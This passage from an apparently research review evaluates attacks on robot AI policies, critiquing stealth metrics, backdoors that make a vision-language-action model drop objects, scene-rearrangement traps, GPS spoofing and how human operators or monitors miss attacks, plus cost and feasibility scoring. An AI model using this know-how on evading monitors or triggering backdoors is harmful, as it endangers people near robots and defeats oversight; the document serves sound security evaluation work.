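The attacks on ACT were much stealthier by both measures, but they succeeded less often. Individual values are harder to interpret, partly because the paper doesn't give a unit for AC. Two actions can't differ by more than 3.14 radians, so 10.3 must be in degrees or be a total over many steps. The results table also has no AC for unattacked runs, so it's unclear whether 0.73 is unusual for Baku. As with the distances in the *BadWAM* study, neither measure shows how often a monitor would detect an attack.

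An attack can also score low on one measure and high on the other. Of the nine attacks on Baku, the one on the apple-cutting task had the lowest AC (0.73) but the highest AD (2.08). The attack on opening a box with scissors had the highest AC (10.3) but an AD of only 0.22. A monitor that checks for sudden turns would probably catch the scissors attack more easily, while one that checks for unusual actions would catch the apple-cutting attack.

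Action deviation has more serious problems. The paper prints it as

AD = |Σₜ d(αₜ)/d(βₜ) − 1|

where αₜ is the attacked action at step t and βₜ is the original one. The function d is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far an action lies from the average action in the dataset, allowing for how much actions normally vary:

d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Because d measures distance from the average and ignores direction, opposite actions can have the same d. Suppose the average sideways movement is zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Without the attack, the policy would move a knife 2 cm left, towards an apple. The attack makes it move the knife 2 cm right, towards a person. Both actions have a distance of 2, so the ratio of their distances is 1 and the deviation is zero.

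This is defensible if the monitor only checks whether each action is typical, since both movements are equally typical. But Huang, Wang and colleagues also describe a low AD as a sign that the attacked actions closely mimic the original behaviour, and here the attacked movement is the reverse of the original. Measuring the distance directly between the two actions, √((α − β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (α − β)), would give 4 and reveal the change.

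The formula also lacks brackets to show whether the "− 1" applies to each ratio or once to the total. If an attack changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so over an episode of 100 actions, subtracting once gives 99, while subtracting at every step gives the expected zero. The published values are so low that the researchers presumably subtracted at every step or took an average.

Even then, the absolute value comes after the sum, so errors can cancel. Ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 give a total deviation of zero, while averaging each step's absolute deviation would give 0.5. The ratio also becomes very large when the original action is close to the average, however small the change.

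The researchers may also have applied the formula inconsistently. In a separate test on one task, they report an AD of 4.7 for an attack on Baku that always succeeded. In the main results, the two attacks on Baku that always succeeded have ADs of 0.22 and 0.08.

### When the robot's usual action is the harmful one

Motion measures work only if an attack changes how the robot moves. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that need not change the robot's motion. The attacker leaves the instruction, the model and the sensors alone, and rearranges objects already in the scene so that the robot's usual action becomes harmful. For example, a robot clearing a desk may pull out a book that now supports something heavy.

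The benchmark has 143 scene templates, each with three versions. The usual action works in the *safe* version but causes harm in the *trap* version. The *null-trap* version rearranges the same objects harmlessly, for instance by putting a heavy object beside a book. This checks that the robot isn't just reacting badly to an unfamiliar layout.

In simulation, five policies caused harm in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes but in at most 1.4% of null-trap scenes. Between 82.9% and 90.0% of their actions were identical in the safe and trap versions. *EnvTrap* calls this share the "action consistency rate", which is unrelated to the angle in *ANNIE*. "Identical" presumably allows for small differences, because policies that output continuous movements rarely produce exactly the same numbers from different images.

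When an attack leaves an action unchanged, action deviation is zero. If it leaves a whole sequence of actions unchanged, action consistency is unchanged too. A residual monitor on the arm would probably also show nothing unusual, because the arm moves exactly as commanded until something falls. Liu, Lei and colleagues did not test such monitors, and the 10% to 17% of actions that did change might give some of them a weak signal.

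A detector could flag unusual layouts instead. The null-trap scenes would be a good test of its false-alarm rate, since they are about as unusual as the traps but harmless. If it flagged both equally often, it would not be distinguishing dangerous layouts from harmless rearrangements of furniture.

The researchers' own defence gives a vision-language model the scene and the proposed action, and blocks the action if the model predicts harm. In simulation, this reduced the average rate of harmful outcomes in trap scenes from 83.4% to 7.2%. With three policies on physical robots, the rate fell from 82.4% to 19.5% over 420 trials per condition, but remained at 35% to 50% for traps in which the arm hits an obstacle on its way to the target.

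The study doesn't report the defence's false-alarm rate. The closest substitute is the success rate in safe scenes, which fell from an average of 87.1% to 82.0% in simulation and barely changed on the physical robots. This measure may miss some false alarms, because a robot can choose another action and still finish its task when the defence blocks a safe one. The traps were not well hidden from people, who identified hazards in a sample of 30 scenes with 95.7% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hazardous and safe scenes).

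## Detectability by human operators

An operator may notice an altered input, odd robot behaviour, or a mismatch between the displays and the world. Suppose a robot arm is meant to put a cup on a plate, and an attacker places a patterned patch on the table to make the arm drop it. The operator might spot the patch or see the arm drift away from the plate. An operator in another room might see that the status screen reports the cup on the plate while a camera shows it on the floor.

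An attack can be obvious in one of these ways and hidden in another. The *BadWAM* attacks changed images on their way from the camera to the policy, so someone standing at the table would see nothing wrong with the scene, however large the change. That person could notice the attack only from the arm's movements.

### Estimating whether people will notice an altered input

Researchers often estimate how noticeable an altered image is without asking anyone to look at it. The usual proxy is a *pixel norm*, which measures the total size of the change:

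‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the altered one, and i runs over the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each from 0 to 255. With p = 1, the norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images. As p approaches infinity, it becomes the largest single change, which *BadWAM* limits to about 8 brightness levels.

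The choice of p can reverse the ranking of two attacks by size. Suppose one attack changes 100 values by 8 each, and another changes a single value by 80. The first attack is ten times as large by the 1-norm (800 against 80), the two are equal by the 2-norm (80 each), and the second is ten times as large by the ∞-norm (80 against 8).

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any of these norms matches human judgement. They enrolled 68 people online and analysed the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and increased the strength of each of ten kinds of change until the photograph looked just noticeably different. If a norm matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would have about the same norm, but the median norms were far apart.

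| Photograph and norm | One kind of change | Another kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, 1-norm | Adversarial noise: 1,068,581 | Scattered dots: 8,928 |
| Macaw, 2-norm | Adversarial noise: 1,049 | Every pixel changed: 4,402 |
| Cat, ∞-norm | Small rectangle: 35 | Large square: 12 |

In another comparison, two of the changes each altered 288 red values by the same amount, a, so both had a norm of a × 288^(1/p). In the cat photograph, participants typically noticed the change at a = 37 when the altered values were around the eyes, but only at a = 62 when they were scattered across the image. No value of p can account for this difference, because pixel norms don't depend on where people look.

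The 3-norm came closest to human judgement, though it still varied considerably. Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Their participants expected changes and could look back at the original photograph. Operators usually can't do either, so they would probably miss changes that these participants noticed.

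When an attack places a patch in the scene, researchers often report how much of the image the patch covers. The patch attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* had only modest success when the patch covered up to 1% of the image, but it made the robot fail 77% of episodes at 2% coverage and 99% at 5%. If an overhead camera sees one square metre of table, a square patch would be 14 cm wide at 2% and 22 cm wide at 5%. Anyone at the table could see either, so a small percentage doesn't mean a patch is hard to spot.

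Other proxies estimate how natural a patch looks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses six automatic scores, including SSIM and a measure of visible seams around the patch. By these scores, its patch came closer to an unaltered scene than three older patches did. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, warn that automatic scores predict human perception poorly. They asked 346 people to rate real and altered photographs. An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. None of the six attacks met this standard, although their designers had meant the results to look natural. The attacks altered whole photographs, so a patch on a table might do better or worse.

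Some papers use only pictures to show that an attack is hard to detect. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes a VLA backdoor triggered by a slight change in the robot's starting position. The paper compares this trigger with visible ones in a side-by-side figure and concludes that it is much harder to detect. The trigger adds no strange object to the scene, but the figure can't show whether an operator who knows the robot's usual starting position would notice the change.

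### Visible objects that nobody suspects

An object can be in plain sight and still be stealthy if people don't recognise it as an attack. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella to make drones that follow people come dangerously close. A bystander can easily see an open umbrella but has little reason to connect it with the drone. The paper also includes a 200-person user study of how stealthy the umbrella's patterns were.

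The result of a survey on detectability depends on what participants are asked. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a survey of 121 people about altered road signs. The researchers asked whether each image was likely to appear in daily life, because asking about malicious images could have made participants suspicious. The signs used in the attack included pictures such as pandas, which made them resemble street art. The question measures plausibility, but a driver may find a panda on a stop sign plausible and still report it.

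*SteeringFrames* (2026), a study of picture frames that mislead AI models, asked 15 people which of two images looked more suspicious. Participants picked an older attack as more suspicious than one of the new frames 94% of the time. This forced choice is good for ranking attacks, but participants had to pick an image even if neither would have attracted their attention. The study also found no clear evidence that the new frames looked more suspicious than ordinary ones, but it was too small to exclude a slight difference.

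All these participants looked at images because they were asked to. A robot's user is more likely to be cooking or watching several machines, and may never look at the object.

### Sensitivity and d-prime

Some people report anything unusual, while others wait until they are nearly certain. The *sensitivity index*, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), separates this willingness to raise an alarm from the ability to tell attacks from normal operation:

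d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the person's detection rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means the person does no better than guessing.

An operator who detects 80% of attacks and raises false alarms in 20% of attack-free trials has a sensitivity index, d′, of about 1.7. If the false alarm rate rises to 60%, d′ falls to about 0.6, even though the operator catches the same share of attacks. In the *Illusory Attacks* study, d′ was about 1.3 for the older SA-MDP attack and roughly zero for the illusory one. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence a person weighs is normally distributed and has the same spread with or without an attack.

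Odd behaviour is a poor clue to an attack if the robot is unreliable. Suppose a user treats every failed task as a sign of attack. If the arm fails 40% of clean episodes and 55% of attacked ones, the user's d′ is about 0.4. With a more reliable arm that fails 2% of clean episodes and 52% of attacked ones, d′ is about 2.1. A user can do better by watching how the robot fails. NDTV reported a University of Washington experiment in which flooding a remotely operated surgical robot with useless data made it jerky and harder to use. An experienced operator might recognise this as abnormal.

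A brief search of preprints and the wider web found no 2025 or 2026 study of whether operators notice attacks on VLA-driven robots, though it could have missed one. The closest evidence comes from people supervising drones and ground vehicles.

### The Duke drone experiments

In 2018, researchers at Duke University published the first results of an experiment with simulated drones. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, sent drones to targets, steered them around hazards and counted road junctions in the camera images. Some drones came under *GPS spoofing*, in which false satellite signals make a drone report the wrong position. Spoofed drones turned 30 to 60 degrees off their planned course.

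A message warned the participant 10 to 20 seconds later that the drone might be under attack. The participant then compared the drone's camera view, which the attacker couldn't alter, with its reported position on a map. If, for example, the map showed a coastline but the camera showed a city street, the reported position was false, and the participant could take control and send the drone home. Nearly half of the warnings were false alarms, and participants didn't know how many there would be or when they would come.

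Each participant completed one 18-minute session at each workload.

| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Warnings of real attacks | 3 | 5 |
| False warnings | 3 | 4 |
| Average damage score from hazards | 9.6 | 31.4 |

Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings, which gives a false-alarm rate of 16% and a d′ of about 1.8.

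The researchers also report a success rate above 80% in 47 of 72 sessions (65%). Success includes dismissing a false warning as well as recognising a real attack. Each session had six or nine warnings, so a rate above 80% means at most one mistake. Someone who believed every warning would have been right 50% of the time in the low-workload session and 56% in the other.

The figures for lost drones are inconsistent. The researchers report that 12 participants, or 17%, lost at least one drone, but 12 of 36 is 33%. The 17% is presumably a share of the 72 sessions.

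Higher workload greatly increased the damage from hazards but had no significant effect on detection. Participants who took longer to judge warnings tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.375). The researchers suggest that early detection is better, but another possible explanation is that the participants who found the task hardest were slower and less accurate.

These results can't show whether people would notice an attack without a warning, because the researchers deliberately left that question out. The attacks also weren't subtle. The smallest turn was 30 degrees, and people can detect differences in direction of about 2 degrees.

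Elfar and colleagues (2019) report 641 position checks by 36 participants. Checks based on road patterns had the lowest error rate, 15.0%, compared with 19.3% for landmarks and 20.4% for terrain. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main strategies in the operators' behaviour but found no significant difference in how often each led to correct detection. Both papers almost certainly describe the same experiment as the 2018 results, so they do not independently confirm those results.

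In a separate test, Elfar and colleagues asked people which of two places was less likely to be mistaken for a target. Participants with enough time tended to choose places along a route designed to make spoofing easier to detect. Those under tight time limits showed no such preference, and said they mostly picked the upper image because they had no time to inspect the lower one.

### Attacks without a warning

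In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) put 32 Air Force officers through eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle and an automated alert system. When the system raised a false alarm, 95.3% of the officers' responses were highly desirable. When an attack came without an alert, the officers grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond. Here, 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the system.

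*Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* (2017), Gay's doctoral thesis on experiments with Air Force personnel, found that alerts alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but alerts combined with real attacks did. Gay suggests that an alert can prompt an operator to search more widely, and that what the operator finds may then cause suspicion. A warning is therefore most useful if the operator has something independent to check, like the camera in the Duke experiment.

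### The HoneyBot experiment

Operators without an independent view of the robot may accept false readings. Irvene, Formby and Beyah (2019), in *On Evaluating the Effectiveness of the HoneyBot*, studied this kind of deception with attackers as the targets. HoneyBot is a decoy robot that carries out safe commands and only simulates unsafe ones.

Forty people steered the robot through a maze from a web page that showed a map and live sensor readings. They had 60 seconds, which was not enough time without taking shortcuts marked with danger signs. The real maze had walls in those places. When a participant took a shortcut, the physical robot stopped and the page switched to simulated readings without notice.

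Of the 14 participants who took a shortcut, 10 (71%) later rated the apparent accuracy of the readings 4 or 5 out of 5. Of all 40 participants, 22 (55%) gave one of those ratings for the experiment as a whole. Irvene and colleagues conclude that participants could not tell simulated readings from real ones, but caution that the sample was small.

This is only indirect evidence that operators would miss an attack. The survey asked whether the readings were accurate, not whether they were real or whether anything seemed suspicious, and a person can find a reading plausible while doubting its source. With 14 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the 71% is about 45% to 88%. Participants were also in a hurry and had no camera view of the maze, which could have shown them that the robot wasn't moving.

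### When attacks are rare

Attacks were common in these experiments, so an operator's alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose attackers target one mission in 100, and an operator detects 80% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 20% of clean missions. In 10,000 missions, the operator would detect 80 of the 100 attacks and raise false alarms in 1,980 of the 9,900 clean missions. Only 80 of the 2,060 alarms, or about 4%, would be correct.

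An operator with the same d′ could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. With a hit rate of 50%, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 5% and about 10% of alarms would be right, but the operator would miss half of the attacks.

Prior warning helps more. Suppose software flags every attack and 3% of clean missions, and the operator checks only the flagged missions, with the same accuracy as the Duke participants. The operator would confirm 78 real attacks and about 48 false alarms, so 62% of the confirmed cases would be real attacks. That figure may be too high, because about three quarters of the warnings would be false, compared with just under half in the experiment. Operators who see mostly false warnings may start to dismiss them without checking.

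### Whether detection comes in time

Even a correct alarm prevents harm only if the operator has time to act:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the robot < time until harm

If a robot's knife is 20 cm from a user's hand and moves towards it at 250 mm/s, the ISO limit for "reduced speed", it reaches the hand in 0.8 seconds. A user who needs half a second to notice and another half to press the stop button is too late, even if they notice every attack. A drone that drifts off course may give its operator several minutes to respond.

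The Duke success rates don't include this condition. Participants could answer at any time before the drone left the map or the session ended, so a correct answer could come long after the attack began. A late answer may still let the operator recover the drone, but not stop it from photographing the wrong building or entering forbidden airspace.

A tester can measure whether operators notice attacks in time by recording when each operator tries to stop the robot and when the harm occurs, or would have occurred. If operators notice 80 of 100 attacks on the cup task but stop the arm before the cup falls in 30, the detection rate is 80%, but detection prevents the damage in only 30% of attacks. The other 50 detections may still help operators find the patch and remove it before the next task.

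## What an attack costs to mount

Two attacks with the same success rate and stealth can require very different resources and access. One may require a printed sticker and a minute in somebody's kitchen, while the other requires a copy of the robot's model and control of its network connection. These requirements have no common unit, so researchers have to measure them separately.

### Parts of the cost

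| Part of the cost | Unit | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | Number of queries | In preparation, at each attempt, or both |
| Computation | Processor-hours, or seconds per action | In preparation, at each attempt, or both |
| Altered training data | Share of training examples | Once |
| Altered camera images | Share of frames | At each attempt |
| Equipment | Money, or a category such as "specialised" | Mostly once |
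| Expertise | A category such as "layman" or "expert" | Mostly once |
| Preparation time | Hours or days of work | Once |
| Physical access | What the attacker must reach or touch | Once if an object can stay in place, otherwise at each attempt |
| Time on site | Minutes | As for physical access |

The percentage of training data altered is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset. Altering 1% means changing 2 demonstrations out of 200, or 10,000 out of a million. Query counts also need to be given with the length of activity they cover. The 16 queries in *BadWAM* covered one chunk of movements, so an episode of 20 chunks would take 320.

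A researcher's costs are a poor guide to an attacker's. Researchers pay for clean baseline runs, repeated trials and someone to stop the robot in an emergency. The $250,000 test vehicle that Shen and colleagues mention is a cost of measuring attacks on cars, since an attacker doesn't have to own the victim's car. By contrast, *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a testbed for vehicle cameras with about $70 of hardware. Researchers also get some things free that an attacker would have to buy or steal. A team that trains its own policy already has the weights, and it can enter its own laboratory without risking arrest.

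### Cost per success

If all the costs can be put in money, they combine into one figure:

cost per success = F/N + c/p

F is the one-off cost of preparation, N is the number of successes the attacker wants, c is the cost of each attempt and p is the success rate. An attacker needs 1/p attempts per success on average, or 2.5 attempts at a 40% success rate.

Suppose attacks A and B each cost 10 per attempt. Attack A costs 2,000 to prepare and works 40% of the time, while attack B costs 6,000 to prepare and works 80% of the time.

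| Successes wanted | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 + 25 = 125 | 300 + 12.50 = 312.50 |
| 320 | 6.25 + 25 = 31.25 | 18.75 + 12.50 = 31.25 |
| 1,000 | 2 + 25 = 27 | 6 + 12.50 = 18.50 |

Somebody who wants to disrupt a few robots should choose A, although B works twice as often. B becomes cheaper only above 320 successes.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same cost and chance of success, that all successes are worth the same, that the attacker can keep trying, and that the attack keeps working. Quick repairs raise the cost per success most for attacks that are expensive to prepare. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw after 200 successes, an attacker who chose B expecting 1,000 will have paid 42.50 per success, compared with 35 for A.

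The result also depends on how accurately the success rate was measured. If A's 40% came from 4 successes in 10 trials, the 95% interval runs from 17% to 69%, and the attempts needed for each success could cost from about 15 to 60. Even if B's rate were known exactly, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 85 to 1,950 successes.

A published attack is cheaper to repeat because much of F is spent finding the weakness and trying approaches that fail. Later attackers can skip most of this work, but they still have to pay for equipment, access and adapting the attack to a new target. If publication cut B's preparation cost from 6,000 to 500 and the cost of each attempt stayed the same, 20 successes would cost 37.50 each, less than a third of the figure for A.

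### Sparse and dense attacks in ANNIE

Few robot studies report enough data to fill in this formula. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) measures cost mainly by *attack frequency*, the share of camera frames that the attacker alters. It treats a lower share as more realistic because frequent access to the robot's image stream is hard to get.

Their main results come from a *dense* attack, which alters every frame. For one scenario with the policy Baku, they also tested *sparse* attacks, which alter only some frames. One altered every second frame and another every third, and both succeeded less often than the dense attack. An adaptive sparse attack altered more frames early in the movement, when a strong push sets its direction, and fewer towards the end. It altered one frame in 3.05 on average and still succeeded every time, as the dense attack did.

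In an episode of 200 frames, the adaptive attack alters about 66 images instead of all 200. It altered almost the same share of frames as the attack that changed every third frame (32.8% against 33.3%), so its advantage must have come from timing. The evidence is weak, however, because if each version had the study's usual 20 test runs, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%.

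Altering only a third of the frames saves most of the computation, because the attacker calculates fewer altered images. But the attacker still needs the policy's weights and a way to change images throughout the task. The choice of frames depends on a separate attack model, so the attacker presumably has to read even the unaltered frames. The attacker also has to train that model for each scenario, on about 240 example sequences, and this preparation is the same for dense and sparse attacks.

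The study includes one test of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Success against the policy ACT fell from 50% to 10% when the researchers used a substitute model they had trained themselves instead of the real weights. If each attempt cost 10, the average cost of attempts per success would rise from 20 to 100. An attacker who wanted 50 successes would spend 4,000 less on attempts with the real weights, so stealing them would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 4,000 more than training the substitute.

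These prices are invented because the paper gives none. It also omits working hours, computing time and query counts. Readers can work out the number of failed attempts from the success rates (six of the ten hardware trials, for instance), but not how many versions of the attack the researchers tried and abandoned. Huang, Wang and colleagues write that attackers can "easily" change images on their way to a cloud server over public Wi-Fi, but they don't estimate the effort. The *BadWAM* study reports both the queries and the seconds of computation for each chunk of movements.

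### Capturing a drone's receiver and controlling its flight

Research on GPS spoofing shows how much the cost of an attack depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. In June 2012, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys tested a spoofer on their university's drone at a missile range in New Mexico (*Drone Hack*, 2012). The drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground, some 620 metres from the transmitter, and the false signals captured its GPS receiver at once. When the receiver reported a false movement, the autopilot flew the other way to correct it. In the last three demonstrations, the drone dropped sharply towards the ground.

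Shepard and colleagues captured the drone's receiver but achieved only short-term control of its flight, with a safety pilot on hand. An autopilot normally uses its reported position to correct its own errors, and spoofing breaks that feedback loop. The person running the spoofer must then make the corrections, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time. Full control would also require a model of how the autopilot reacts and an estimate of where the drone is meant to go. The researchers judged that it is "not difficult" to make a drone crash with a spoofer, but certainly difficult to control it finely.

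They estimated that more than 100 academic researchers could build a comparable spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work. Cheaper commercial equipment would not allow such a seamless takeover, but they thought it could disrupt a drone's navigation. A study that counted captured receivers would therefore treat a crash and a controlled diversion as equal successes, although the diversion takes far more skill and information.

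*An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) found the same gap ten years later in commercial drones from DJI and Autel. The drones were still vulnerable to spoofing, but taking complete control required careful changes to the false signals in real time. The team released its software for further research, so a year of work is probably too high an estimate for anyone starting now.

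### Attack-feasibility ratings

When nobody knows the price of an attack, assessors can rate its difficulty instead. The best-developed method for vehicles comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for road-vehicle cybersecurity, in which assessors give each attack path one of four feasibility ratings. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a "high" rating means the attack takes little effort, and "very low" means it takes a very large amount of effort.

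The standard leaves open how to reach the rating, but an annex offers three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the point values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
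| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The method derives from the one used in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluation manual (Common Criteria, 2022) defines the factors in more detail. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. An "easy" window, for example, means the attacker needs access for less than a day and uses fewer than ten copies. Expertise or equipment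 can often replace time, in which case the evaluator considers the combination that takes the least overall effort.

The two schemes use "high" in opposite ways. A high rating in the Common Criteria means that an attack is difficult, because it describes the ability an attacker needs, while a high rating in ISO/SAE 21434 means that the attack is easy.

Their time scales differ too. The Common Criteria assign 4 points to an attack that takes up to a month and 7 to one that takes up to two months, whereas the automotive scale jumps from 4 to 17 after one month. An attack that needs an expert (6 points) and nothing else unusual totals 10 on both scales if it takes four weeks. If it takes six weeks, it totals 13 in the Common Criteria, which is in the same band, but 23 on the automotive scale, where its feasibility drops from high to low.

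Even the automotive scale has been published in more than one version. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) gives 4 points for up to six months, which would put the six-week attack back at 10. Breier and Hou's values match the Common Criteria wherever the categories coincide, so they are probably correct. A rating should be reported with the points table used to calculate it.

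The manual warns that the points are "not mathematically proven". The basic calculation also leaves out the chance of success, so an attack that works 1% of the time can get the same rating as one that always works. Repeated attempts raise the score only if they take more time, need more access or use up more copies of the product. In the manual's example, an attacker guesses a numerical code from 5,026 possibilities at 60 guesses an hour. The average attack takes 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours, and scores 1 point for time. If a robot broke something every time an attack failed, the number of attempts would matter much more than the hours.

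### Rating a sticker and an altered camera feed

Two attacks described earlier require very different access. Iranmanesh and Liu's attacker puts a sticker with a printed word in a home, while the attacker in *ANNIE* changes camera images inside the robot's own system. The table applies the automotive scale to both, although the scale was not designed for household robots. The first assessor's assumptions favour the attacker, and the second's are less favourable but still reasonable.

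| Factor | Sticker, first assessor | Sticker, second assessor | Altered images, first assessor | Altered images, second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1 | 11 | 11 | 49 |
| Feasibility | High | High | High | Very low |

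The two assessors' scores for the sticker attack differ by 10 points, but both give a high rating. The second assessor assumes that the attacker has trouble getting into the home and must find out whether printed words mislead this robot's vision model.

The rating for the altered images depends almost entirely on the assessor's assumptions. The first assessor assumes that the robot runs a published model and sends its images over public Wi-Fi. The second assumes that the weights are private and that somebody tampered with the camera during manufacture. The threat model of Huang, Wang and colleagues includes both routes, so neither assessor has misread the paper. A detailed description of one route could have prevented most of this disagreement.

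Labels such as "white-box" are not enough to determine how hard an attack is to mount. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* applies the automotive ratings to published camera attacks and bases the knowledge score on whether each attack is white-, grey- or black-box. This method is consistent, but a white-box attack on a model that anyone can download needs no secret knowledge. A black-box attack such as *BadWAM* scores as needing little knowledge, but the hard part is intercepting the images.

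The choice of method can reverse which of the two attacks is rated more feasible. The simplest method in the standard's annex rates attacks only by where they come from. Attacks over a network are rated high, and attacks that need physical access are rated very low. An assessor who counts the sticker as physical access would have to rate it as far less feasible than changing images over the internet. Breier and Hou criticise this method because it gives unprotected and well-protected components the same rating whenever the attacker has to touch them.

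### How far assessors agree

Breier and Hou found a similar spread when they rated four attacks on vehicle hardware with the points method, varying only whether the attack was already public and who carried it out. A vehicle's owner, for example, gets 0 points for window of opportunity, while a stranger who would have to remove a part and put it back unnoticed gets 10. Three of the four attacks changed rating, and one received all four ratings.

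Direct measurements of agreement come from other kinds of security scoring. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical for 60% of the controls and within one level of each other for 96.7%. Agreement was better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment system for AI agents. Eight people using a fixed scoring guide matched the reference severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. They were told which system design to assume for each threat, which removes the kind of disagreement seen between the two assessors of the altered images.

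*A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* found that splitting threats into smaller parts did not make raters more consistent overall, although it seemed to help the most expert raters.

Agreement within one level would also be less reassuring on the automotive scale, because its steps are uneven. Moving from moderate to difficult access adds 6 points, and increasing the elapsed time from one month to six months adds 13, while the whole "low" band is 5 points wide. The formula may matter less than these inputs. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the points method with a simpler one that estimates elapsed time from the other four factors. Given identical inputs, the two methods produced the same rating in 189 of 256 combinations and never differed by more than one level. The researchers expect different experts to choose different inputs, and note that no scoring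 system can correct for that.

Publishing an attack changes the inputs to its score, even when assessors agree. Suppose an attacker changes a robot's images over Wi-Fi but must first obtain confidential weights. An expert who develops the attack in five months scores 17 + 6 + 7 + 1 = 31 points, so feasibility is very low. Once the method and code are public, a follower who is only proficient and needs a week scores 1 + 3 + 7 + 1 = 12, so feasibility is high even though the robot is no weaker than before. Huang, Wang and colleagues have released their code, but a follower with a new task would still have to train a new attack model.

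Smart card evaluators deal with this by rating the effort to create an attack separately from the effort to repeat it on another card. Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. The two kinds of effort correspond closely to F and c in the formula for cost per success. Robot researchers could report both without knowing any prices, by stating how long the attack took to develop and how long it takes to repeat on a second robot.

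## Comparing results across robots, models and simulation

If an attack scores 90% on one robot and 40% on another, the second robot is not necessarily more secure. It may have an extra camera or an easier task, or the testers may have had to change the attack to run it there.

Testers can run an attack unchanged on a new robot, which measures its *transfer*, or build a new version for each robot. An attack that transfers badly may work well once the attacker adapts it, so a low transfer score is weak evidence that the new robot is safe.

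### What changes with the platform

| Difference | How it can change the score on the cup task |
|---|---|
| Body and speed | A fast, heavy arm travels further on one bad command and may hit the cup before it can correct itself |
| Camera placement | A patch by the plate may look large to a camera on the wrist and small to one overhead, and may leave the view as the arm moves |
| Action encoding | An attack designed to change one model's action codes may have no equivalent codes to change in another |
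| Control rate | A robot that takes new images more often has more chances to see a malicious sign, but also more chances to recover |
| Task difficulty | A small error matters more when the arm must put the cup on a saucer than on a wide tray |
| Clean success rate | An arm that often drops the cup anyway has a high untargeted score before anyone attacks it |
| Safety stops | An arm that halts on unexpected contact does less damage, but it still fails the task |

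An attack's success can depend heavily on where the trigger appears in the camera's view. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a VLA open its gripper, and so drop what it is holding, when a trigger appears. In simulation, a visual trigger worked in 99.5% of episodes when it appeared in the part of the image used in training, 85.5% when it appeared in the bottom-right corner, and 0.5% when it appeared in the centre. A robot with its camera in a different place could therefore seem immune to the same object on the same table.

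A robot's control rate can affect whether an attack counts as successful. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance, which is the length of one action at LIBERO's usual 20 actions a second. If another robot took five actions a second and the backdoor always took over at the next action, the gripper would meet the deadline only about a quarter of the time when the trigger appeared at a random moment.

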